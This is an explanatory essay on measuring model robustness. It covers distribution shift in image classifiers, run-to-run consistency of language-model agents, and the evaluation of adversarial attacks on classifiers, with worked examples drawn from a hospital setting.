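The choice of images clearly matters a lot. But the first set produced the largest drop even though it was supposed to be as easy as the original, which had a selection frequency of 0.71.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had estimated each frequency from only about ten workers. The Flickr pool contained many unclear images, and some of these got high estimates by chance and entered the new test set. In a simple model of the process, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set resembles the original test set and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool, where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe how clear the pool's images are. With α = β = 2, the share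 is 71% for ten workers and 91% for 40.

When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the rebuilt set. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

This makes harder images the best explanation for most of the drop, but the drop still partly reflects a weakness in the models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on the two test sets. The same bias can arise when a hospital matches new photographs to old ones using a quickly assigned quality grade. The hospital should have graders reassess the chosen photographs without knowing which set they come from.

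### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new accuracy against its old one, the points fell close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

This pattern, which researchers call "accuracy on the line", affects how one should judge a drop. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate under the new conditions, but the first loses less. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they compare each model with what its ordinary score predicts:

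effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

Here β is the line fitted to models without special robustness training. With the ImageNet line above, a model that scores 80% on the old test should score 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 72% instead, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

The raw drop is a poor substitute, because more accurate models may lose less for no special reason. Recht and colleagues show this with a toy model, which they offer as an illustration. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. If the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, then

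Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

On this scale, the accuracies on two test sets fall on an exact straight line as s varies. Suppose σ is 1 and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. The accuracy of a classifier with a skill of 1.5 then falls from 86% to 76%, and that of one with a skill of 2.5 falls only from 96% to 92%. Both classifiers are on the line, so both have an effective robustness of zero.

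Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on more varied data, but this helped only sometimes. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of +2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million images from Google had −0.23 points.

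Effective robustness can also rise while a model's accuracy on the changed data falls. On difficult video frames, models trained to resist attacks averaged 6.7 points above the line, but those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this change in accuracy, which they call relative robustness, and want both numbers to be positive.

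The line depends on which test counts as ordinary. CLIP, a type of model trained on images paired with text from the web, became known for scoring well above the line fitted to ImageNet models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out the size of CLIP's training set as the cause, because training on a random subset of the same data changes accuracy but not effective robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, another image collection. Whichever dataset served as the ordinary test, the models trained on the other one looked more robust. A model tends to score lower on a test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower accuracy for it on the shifted test, and that prediction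 is easier to exceed.

### Holding out hospitals, regions and years

To test how a model might perform in a new place or period, a developer can keep whole hospitals, regions or years out of the training data and test the model on them. WILDS, a collection of benchmarks, does this for several real tasks. In one, models classify satellite images. They are trained on images from 2002 to 2013, tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and scored by their accuracy in the region where they do worst. In another, models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras at locations missing from the training data. In a third, they look for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training data.

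Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to find out how far the pattern extends. A straight line explained 98% of the variation between models on the satellite images. On the animal photographs, it explained 88% for models pretrained on ImageNet and 54% for models trained from scratch. In the tasks where they checked, changing the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it.

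A single held-out hospital is only one example of a new hospital, even if it supplies thousands of photographs. In an invented example, a model scores 0.88, 0.91, 0.84, 0.90 and 0.72 at five hospitals that supplied no training data, with 10,000 photographs from each. Each score has a standard error of less than half a percentage point. But the standard deviation between hospitals is 0.077, so the 95% range for the average score over all similar hospitals is 0.85 ± 2.78 × 0.077/√5, or about 0.75 to 0.95. More photographs from the same five hospitals would hardly narrow this range. The calculation also assumes that the five are a fair sample of the hospitals where the model will be used, which is rarely true of hospitals that volunteer for research.

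### Where the line breaks

The tumour task did not follow this pattern. Among models that were 95% accurate on tissue from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Applying stronger variations to the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it. The pattern also fit poorly for some kinds of artificial damage, especially random noise.

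Sometimes the line slopes downwards, so models with better ordinary scores do worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. The pneumonia experiments by Zech and colleagues showed broadly the same pattern.

Shortcuts may be common even though many benchmarks show a rising line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these benchmarks change the data in ways that leave the shortcut useful. Suppose one retinopathy model uses only the retina and is 85% accurate everywhere. Another also uses the printed caption and is 92% accurate at the training hospitals, where cameras print captions mainly on photographs of sicker patients. In a new region with the same pattern, the second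 model might score 91% and look more robust than the first. A region tests for the shortcut only if the pattern fails there, for example because every camera prints a caption. In that region, the second model might score 70%.

They derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal a shortcut, prove that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold, and report that most leading benchmarks still show the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) presents their advice to prefer benchmarks without the line and to avoid averaging results over several datasets. A developer can look for natural events that break a suspected link, such as a pandemic or, in the eye example, a hospital's switch to a camera that prints no captions.

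An average can hide the patients harmed by a correlation that still helps overall at new hospitals. This is the best answer so far to sceptics who say that such a correlation is useful and that calling it a shortcut is unfair. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the training sources and accuracy at a new source was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the new X-rays on which this correlation was as low as possible. On 55,000 of the 71,433 images, it was −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the training sources tended to do worse on those images.

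Hard images alone do not explain the reversal, because the images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero. The result also held for models that were not used to choose the subset. But these models were tested on the same images used to choose it, and the search was designed to find a negative correlation. The result shows that the reversal occurs on a large group of X-rays, but not that any real clinic receives that mix. The size of the group also depends on the task. In a benchmark of sketches, the search found a clearly negative correlation on no more than 250 of 3,929 images.

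Several methods estimate a model's accuracy at a new site without labelled data from that site, for example by using the model's confidence in its predictions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and reports that they fail on datasets with a strong spurious correlation between an attribute and the label. A hospital that suspects its model relies on such a correlation therefore still needs specialists to label some of its own cases.

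### Equal test scores, different models

The spread in the tumour task is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called underspecification. Many different models can do equally well on the training data and the ordinary test, and arbitrary details, such as the random seed, determine which one the developer gets. These models can rely on different features and so behave differently once conditions change. In one of D'Amour and colleagues' examples, retinopathy models that differed only in their seeds performed similarly on ordinary test images but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

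A close fit to a rising line limits this problem, because models with equal ordinary scores then have nearly equal scores on the shifted data. Where the fit is poor, a developer can't use the ordinary score to choose a model.

To check for underspecification, a developer retrains the model several times with different seeds and runs the same stress tests on every copy. Suppose five copies of the retinopathy model all score 0.92 on the ordinary test, and the developer tolerates a drop of up to 0.05. On the same 1,000 photographs from scanner D, they score 0.88, 0.85, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.74 (invented figures). The standard deviation between copies is 0.053, more than four times the sampling error of a single score, so sampling error doesn't explain the differences. Only the first copy passes. A developer who had trained and tested only that copy would report that the method produces models that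 work with scanner D, but a version retrained next year would probably fail.

A hospital that has bought one fixed copy needs test results only for that copy until the supplier sends an update. Evaluating a claim about the training method requires testing several copies. A developer who picks the copy with the best score on scanner D must test it again on other photographs from that scanner.

In the tumour task, Miller and colleagues still found a wide spread among models after averaging each one over ten training runs, so network design and other training choices must matter as well as the seed. A developer who varies only the seed may therefore underestimate how much the outcome depends on arbitrary decisions.

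### What counts as new for a large pretrained model

All of these tests depend on the tester knowing which conditions the training data covered. This was easy to know for ImageNet models, but developers now train large models on billions of images and texts from the web, and this data covers many of the conditions that older benchmarks treated as new.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web images already contain blur and JPEG compression, so most of the distortions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to models trained on such images. High scores could mean that these models cope better with unfamiliar images, or only that they saw similar distortions in training. *LAION-C* uses six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. These were hard for the models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers.

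Researchers used CLIP to test the role of familiarity directly. CLIP was good at recognizing objects in drawings and paintings, even after earlier researchers had removed near-copies of the test images from its training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that many other drawings and paintings remained. It reports that CLIP models trained only on a filtered set of 57 million natural photographs did significantly worse on drawings and paintings, so much of the original success came from training on such images.

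Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the score is used to claim. If a museum wants to sort its paintings, it's fine to train the model on paintings. But the model's score on paintings is poor evidence that it will work well on kinds of images that weren't in its training data.

Uncertainty about what data a model saw in pretraining also affects research on training methods. Researchers usually test these methods by training a model on some domains and testing it on another. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the standard definition of domain generalization does not address pretrained weights, which may already reflect data like the held-out domain. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* says it is still unclear whether recent gains on these benchmarks come from better methods or from stronger pretraining.

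Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty. They tested vision-language models on the subsets where other models had shown a negative correlation, and found positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as proof of robustness. Nobody had trained these models specifically on the benchmarks' training sources, so the data on both sides of the comparison may have been new to them. Or, since many of the datasets are public, both sides may have been in their training data.

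A hospital can rule out exact copies of training images by testing on photographs taken after the developer finished training the model, but similar images are harder to rule out because a new camera may produce images much like those from an old one. If the developer won't disclose the training data, the hospital can test whether the model works with scanners B, C and D, but not whether it would work with a scanner unlike any in its training data.

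## Measuring how steady language models and agents are

The retinopathy model always returns the same score for the same photograph. Suppose the hospital also uses a language-model agent to rebook eye appointments. Patients write to it in their own words, so no list of scanners or settings can cover its inputs. For each request, it looks up a record, checks the clinic's rules, searches for a free slot and changes a database. An early mistake can spoil every later step. If the agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only 67% of requests (invented figures).

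The same request can also produce a different result on a second attempt. A setting called the temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Setting it to zero removes this randomness but not all variation. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The difference may change one word, and an agent may then run a different search.

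A tester therefore has to repeat the same request as well as vary it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes consistency across identical requests from consistency across changed ones, and treats the former as part of correctness for agents because the systems they run in often retry tasks.

### Agreement between identical runs

Rabanser and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, run each task K times and record the share of successes, p. Their outcome consistency is the average over all T tasks of a simple score:

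outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula is based on the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This variance is at most 0.25, so dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1, 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

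Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Always solves the same six tasks, never the other four | Solves every task in three of five runs |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| Chance of at least one success in five new runs, average task | 60% | 99% |
| Chance of five successes in five new runs, average task | 60% | 8% |

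The last two figures for agent B are 1 − 0.4⁵ and 0.6⁵, assuming that its true success rate is 0.6 on every task and that runs are independent. Researchers call these two measures pass@5 and pass^5. A hospital could use agent A if it learned which four kinds of request the agent fails and sent those to staff. Staff couldn't know in advance which requests to take over from agent B, because it is equally likely to fail on any of them.

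Outcome consistency is also high for agents that keep failing the same tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file handling, lists 15 agents. The weakest, with an accuracy of 12.9%, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, level with the best. This is partly because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. An agent with accuracy a therefore has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.55 at 12.9% accuracy but only 0.04 at 60%. Reports of outcome consistency should therefore include accuracy. The share of tasks solved in every run avoids the problem, because tasks the agent always fails don't count toward it.

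The consistency score also depends on the number of runs. If c is the consistency an agent would show over endless runs, its expected score from K independent runs is c + (1 − c)/K. An agent with a true success rate of 0.6 on every task would score about 0.23 on average with five runs and 0.09 with 20, because runs on some tasks all agree by luck. A tester can correct for this by computing (K × score − 1)/(K − 1), which turns a score of 0.60 from five runs into 0.50.

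An early version of the study used a faulty formula for consistency. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, that formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same result. A task solved in four of five runs now scores 0.36. Consistency figures from the preprint are therefore not comparable with the final ones.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare how agents reach their results. Across repeated runs, agents tended to use the same kinds of action but in a different order. This matters to anyone auditing the agent's work, even if every run succeeds. Costs also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

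### Accuracy after a harmless change

For changed conditions, Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under the change / baseline accuracy, or 1 if the ratio is higher

They compute it for three kinds of change: reworded instructions (prompt robustness); format changes that leave the content alone, such as a time written as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" (environment robustness); and tools that sometimes fail (fault robustness).

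The ratio compares only totals, so it can stay the same even when many individual results change. Suppose the booking agent handles 60 of 100 requests correctly. After rewording, it fails 15 of those 60 but succeeds on 15 others. Its accuracy is still 60%, so its prompt robustness is a perfect 1, even though the result changed for 30 patients because of the rewording or by chance.

The flip rate, 30% here, measures how often the result changes but doesn't separate those two causes. Even with identical wording, two runs of Agent B would give different results on 48% of tasks (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The tester should therefore run the original wording twice as a control. If identical runs disagree on 22 of the 100 requests, rewording adds only about eight more disagreements.

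The cap at 1 causes a smaller distortion. Even if rewording has no real effect, chance will lower accuracy in some tests and raise it in others, but only the drops affect the score. A weak agent can also get a high ratio. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows an accuracy of only 20.5% on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, but scores of 1.000 for both prompt and fault robustness, because neither kind of change lowered its accuracy.

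### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of the original 50 tau-bench airline tasks, in which an agent changes bookings for a simulated customer. They left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team also gave each agent five rewordings of every task, changed the format of its data and tools, and injected faults into tool calls at a nominal rate of 20%.

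The agents handled the faults and format changes well. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 had a fault robustness of at least 0.95. The models differed more in their response to rewording, with prompt robustness ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84.

The newest models were more accurate but not always steadier. On GAIA, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives 62.8% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.60. On the more structured tau-bench tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page gives 79.5% accuracy, an outcome consistency of 0.83 and a prompt robustness of 1.000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structure limits the effect of a misreading. A reworded booking request still leads to one of a few valid actions, but rewording a research question can send an agent to entirely different websites.

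They also report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some of that consistency may come from failing repeatedly, which the measure also scores as consistent.

The tau-bench results come from so few tasks that accuracy moves by almost four percentage points if one task changes from always solved to never solved. The study also used only one agent program per benchmark, and its temperature of zero may make agents look steadier than they are at the settings people use.

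### How severe the faults were

The 20% fault rate overstates what the agents faced. According to the published pseudocode, the testing software intercepts one call in five and then retries it up to three times on the agent's behalf. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the share of calls that actually return a fault to the agent is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls would meet at least one fault in about 19% of runs, compared with 89% if one call in five really failed. The high scores show that agents cope with occasional faults, which is a much weaker result.

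*Claw-Eval* (2026) describes a harder test, in which up to 60% of calls to simulated services returned an error or were delayed by a few seconds. The share of tasks that models solved in at least one of three runs barely fell, but the share they solved in all three fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, but the gap between its two shares still grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points. A tester who counted only the best of several attempts would have concluded that the faults did little harm.

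### Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

A measurement of prompt robustness depends on the quality of the rewordings used. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write theirs in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They instructed it to preserve all the information, but the only filter they describe removes rewordings shorter than ten characters.

One of their own samples shows why that isn't enough. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but the rewording says that the tower is in France and asks about Paris, which gives the agent part of the answer. Another sample, from a stronger setting than the main results used, changes a customer's wish to leave after 11 a.m. into a refusal to leave any earlier. If 5% of rewordings changed the right answer, even a perfectly steady and accurate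 agent would score only about 0.95. Rewordings that give away part of the answer raise the score instead.

For a better check, the tester first lists the facts that determine the right result, such as the patient, the date and any limits on the new slot. Someone who has not seen the original request then reads the rewording and writes down what the agent should do. If that differs from the original task, the tester discards the rewording. A second reader compares the two texts to find any added hints. A language model can check the rewordings first, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them, so people should still check a random sample. Automatic rewriting went wrong in six of the 100 edits checked for UNMASK.

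Testers have to check the rewordings for faults before the agent runs, because checking only the ones it failed will raise its score.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent that operates a computer using GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. The paper lists ambiguous instructions as one of three sources of variation, along with randomness during execution and variability in the agent's behaviour. If a patient asks to move an appointment to "next Friday", two runs may book different Fridays, and both may be defensible. The tester should either make the request precise or count a clarifying question as the right response.

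### Does steadiness come with competence?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that once a model masters a task, it becomes steady on that task without further effort. They tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive to answering graduate-level science questions. They posed 100 questions from each dataset in 24 ways each, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings (one with no noise) and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

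Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On the film reviews, models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer all 24 times for 81% to 94% of reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may be able to put less effort into measuring robustness, and that high accuracy on a task suggests a model is ready for use.

Part of this link is unavoidable, because a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give the same answer to different versions of a question. To allow for that, they compare each result with a random baseline in which every answer has the same chance of being right. A 96% accurate model would then get all 24 versions of a question right only 0.96²⁴ = 38% of the time, and real models did so much more often. But this baseline assumes that all questions are equally hard. Any model that finds some questions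 easier than others would beat it, as agent A would, so beating it is weak evidence that competence produces steadiness. The datasets also differ in the number of possible answers. Film reviews have two, while MMLU-Pro, one of the harder sets, has up to ten, so answers to its questions are less likely to agree by chance.

The overall trend is also little help in choosing between two models for one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed in accuracy by one percentage point, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%.

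Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and robustness across the datasets in ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. But on FinQA, one of those datasets, the smallest Llama 3.1 model had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness (0.63), since under this measure, too, a model can score well by failing consistently.

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the same argument. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. An agent with accuracy a must have a consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.88 at 97% accuracy but only 0.36 at 80%. Two agents that are each 80% accurate can therefore differ widely in consistency.

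The two studies mostly measure different things. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared easy tasks with hard ones, which can show that models are steadier on tasks where they are more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues compared models on two benchmarks that none of them had mastered, which can show whether models become steadier as their accuracy improves, even before the tasks become easy.

Two findings do look contradictory. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relation between robustness and GAIA's three difficulty levels, but this rests mainly on faults and format changes, where scores were already close to 1. They make an exception for prompt robustness, the measure closest to the one Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used.

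The remaining disagreement is over whether to measure robustness less. The proposal to do so is based on tests with short answers to fixed questions, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues warn that it may not extend to closed models or tool use. The booking agent uses tools, so the hospital using it has no good reason to skip the robustness tests.

### Results from newer models

Several stronger models have appeared since the Princeton study. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and a program checked the final state of the database.

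| Model | Average accuracy | Solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 was about 9 percentage points more accurate than Kimi-K3, but its lead in the share of tasks solved every time was about 30 points. A modest lead in accuracy can therefore come with a much larger lead in steadiness on tasks that agents have not mastered. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but few of them reliably. Li and colleagues also found that many failed attempts made valid changes to the database and ended without errors, so a hospital could not rely on error messages to catch them.

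Other results are more favourable to the best models. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports that on 467 tasks, the share that leading models solved in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average accuracy. For the small model GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was 26.3 points. This is the opposite of the Princeton finding on size. The choice of measure may partly explain the difference, since only the Princeton score counts tasks that a small model always fails in its favour.

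The drops in these two studies are not directly comparable, because passing every run gets harder as the number of runs grows. A system that succeeds at a task 95% of the time passes five runs in a row 77% of the time but 20 in a row only 36% of the time.

A single attempt at each task may be nearly enough to rank models. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, rankings by single-attempt accuracy and by success in all five runs had a correlation of 0.90. Some correlation is inevitable, since an agent cannot solve more tasks in all five runs than it solves in an average run. Buyers also cannot learn from a ranking how often the top agent fails. The success rate was still about 31 points lower when agents had to solve a task in all five runs rather than at least one.

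Steadiness also depends on the software around the model. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compares two such programs on engineering problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.1% of the problems in all three runs with one program and 72.4% with the other.

The effect can be much larger in open-ended work. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), Claude Opus repeatedly analyzed the same 1,000 customer comments. On a measure of how much the themes changed between runs, the model scored 0.765 when it worked alone and 0.104 when the system tied its answers to a set of categories. However, the system with categories failed to return a valid answer in 2 of 30 attempts, while the model alone always returned one. Categories can also make a system miss the same thing every time, so the tester still has to check whether the themes are right.

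### When variation is welcome

A hospital that asks a language model for ten ideas to reduce missed appointments does not want the same ten every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that diversity is useful in such tasks and suggest leaving out or reweighting measures that conflict with the task's purpose. They also note that an agent that tries different approaches may handle an unexpected obstacle better than one that always follows the same plan.

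Variation also helps when someone can easily check the result and discard the failures. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions in data analysis, each model attempted 48 tasks of one type three times. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23 at least once and 14 all three times, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once and 17 all three times. Differences of three tasks could well be due to chance. If they are real, Claude Sonnet 5 would be the better choice for an analyst who can recognize a correct answer, and GPT-6 Astra for a company that acts on the first answer.

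Programmers usually have tests that reject a bad attempt, so they can often use a less steady model. On hard tasks, they may have few steadier models to choose from. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks, which were written by engineers and chosen to be difficult for current models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, 67.3% and 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But on 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs.

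The booking agent can rarely retry without consequences. If it cancels the wrong appointment, another patient may take the slot before anyone notices. Average scores can also hide the difference between two kinds of agent, which *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes as "consistent but capped" and "sometimes perfect but brittle". On one task with mixed faults, Claude Fable 5 never produced a perfect result, but its worst score was 0.824 and its average was 0.869. A hospital might let such an agent make bookings unattended if the shortfall is harmless, such as a missing reminder, but not if it means a missed patient.

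Even then, the agent's messages to patients can vary in phrasing, so the tester should ignore phrasing and compare the facts in each message and the final state of the database.

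## Measuring resistance to attack in classifiers

The insurer fears that a clinic owner might upload edited eye photographs. Repeating and rewording requests won't show how a model responds to a deliberate attack like this.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model fail. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, to mean a correctly classified input with a small change that makes the model misclassify it.

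Many small changes to an image can add up to change a classifier's output. Suppose a tiny colour image has 3,072 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. A model multiplies each value by +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports "severe" if the total passes a threshold. An attacker who moves every value by 0.03 in the most damaging direction shifts the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift it by about √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.017. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack.

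### The threat model

A threat model has four parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and budget.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. The clinic owner's attack is targeted, because only the answer "severe" brings in money.

A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. Researchers usually test against white-box attackers, who can do everything a black-box attacker can.

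Gilmer and colleagues distinguish several situations according to what the attacker is allowed to change. The attacker may have to make a change that nobody could detect even with the original alongside, or may only have to preserve the content, so that a photograph of a person still clearly shows that person. Other attackers can create an input from scratch, provided that it doesn't look suspicious or that it does its job, as malware must. Some have no restrictions.

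The budget covers computing time and the number of attempts. Tests normally let the attacker choose a method after the model is finished, because a defender who saw the method first could collect examples of it and train on them.

The insurer's written claim limited the size and number of the edits but left out how much the tester knew about the model. It should include this, because a tester who can read the model's parameters can work out promising edits without submitting anything.

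### Robust accuracy and the pixel budget

For a classifier f, a test case x with correct label y, and a change δ, robust accuracy is

the share of test cases for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Leaving the image unchanged is also allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images.

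The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can change every one of these numbers by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the budget on a few pixels. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. Other tests limit only how many pixels change.

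Results under different norms are not comparable. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 3,072 values per image. Changing each value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.0314 × √3,072 = 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the accuracy of ten models was on average 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst of several norms than in the single-norm test.

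Some papers report an attack success rate instead. For classifiers, this is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. A model with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy has an attack success rate of 1 − 75.3/93.6, or about 20%. (For language models, someone must first judge whether each reply counts as a success.)

### What a failed attack proves

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, since a better one might have worked.

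Checking every permitted change to a large network's input is infeasible, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Attacks give an upper bound on it, because each successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that input. A certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the model's answer, gives a lower bound.

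Suppose the retinopathy model classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, an attack breaks 300 of those, and a certificate covers 450 of the rest (these figures are invented). The true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, because the other 150 correctly classified photographs are undecided.

The gap between the two bounds is occasionally less than one percentage point, though for most models it is much wider. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a proven lower bound of 93.32% on its accuracy under attack. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%.

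Even good attacks miss some images that another attack can break. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack with an existing one on CIFAR-10, where each attack may change only a few pixels. The new attack broke 455 images that the existing one missed, but missed 263 that the existing one broke. A tester should run both and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

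### How weak tests made defences look strong

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's loss (its measure of error) would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than the limit, and repeats. With steps of 2 and a limit of 8, a pixel that starts at 120 could rise to 122, 124, 126 and 128, but no higher.

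PGD works only if the gradient is informative. If a defence first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction. Larger changes within the limit may still fool the model. Athalye and colleagues got round such defences by running the model normally but calculating the gradient as if the rounding were not there. For defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

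"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on uninformative gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

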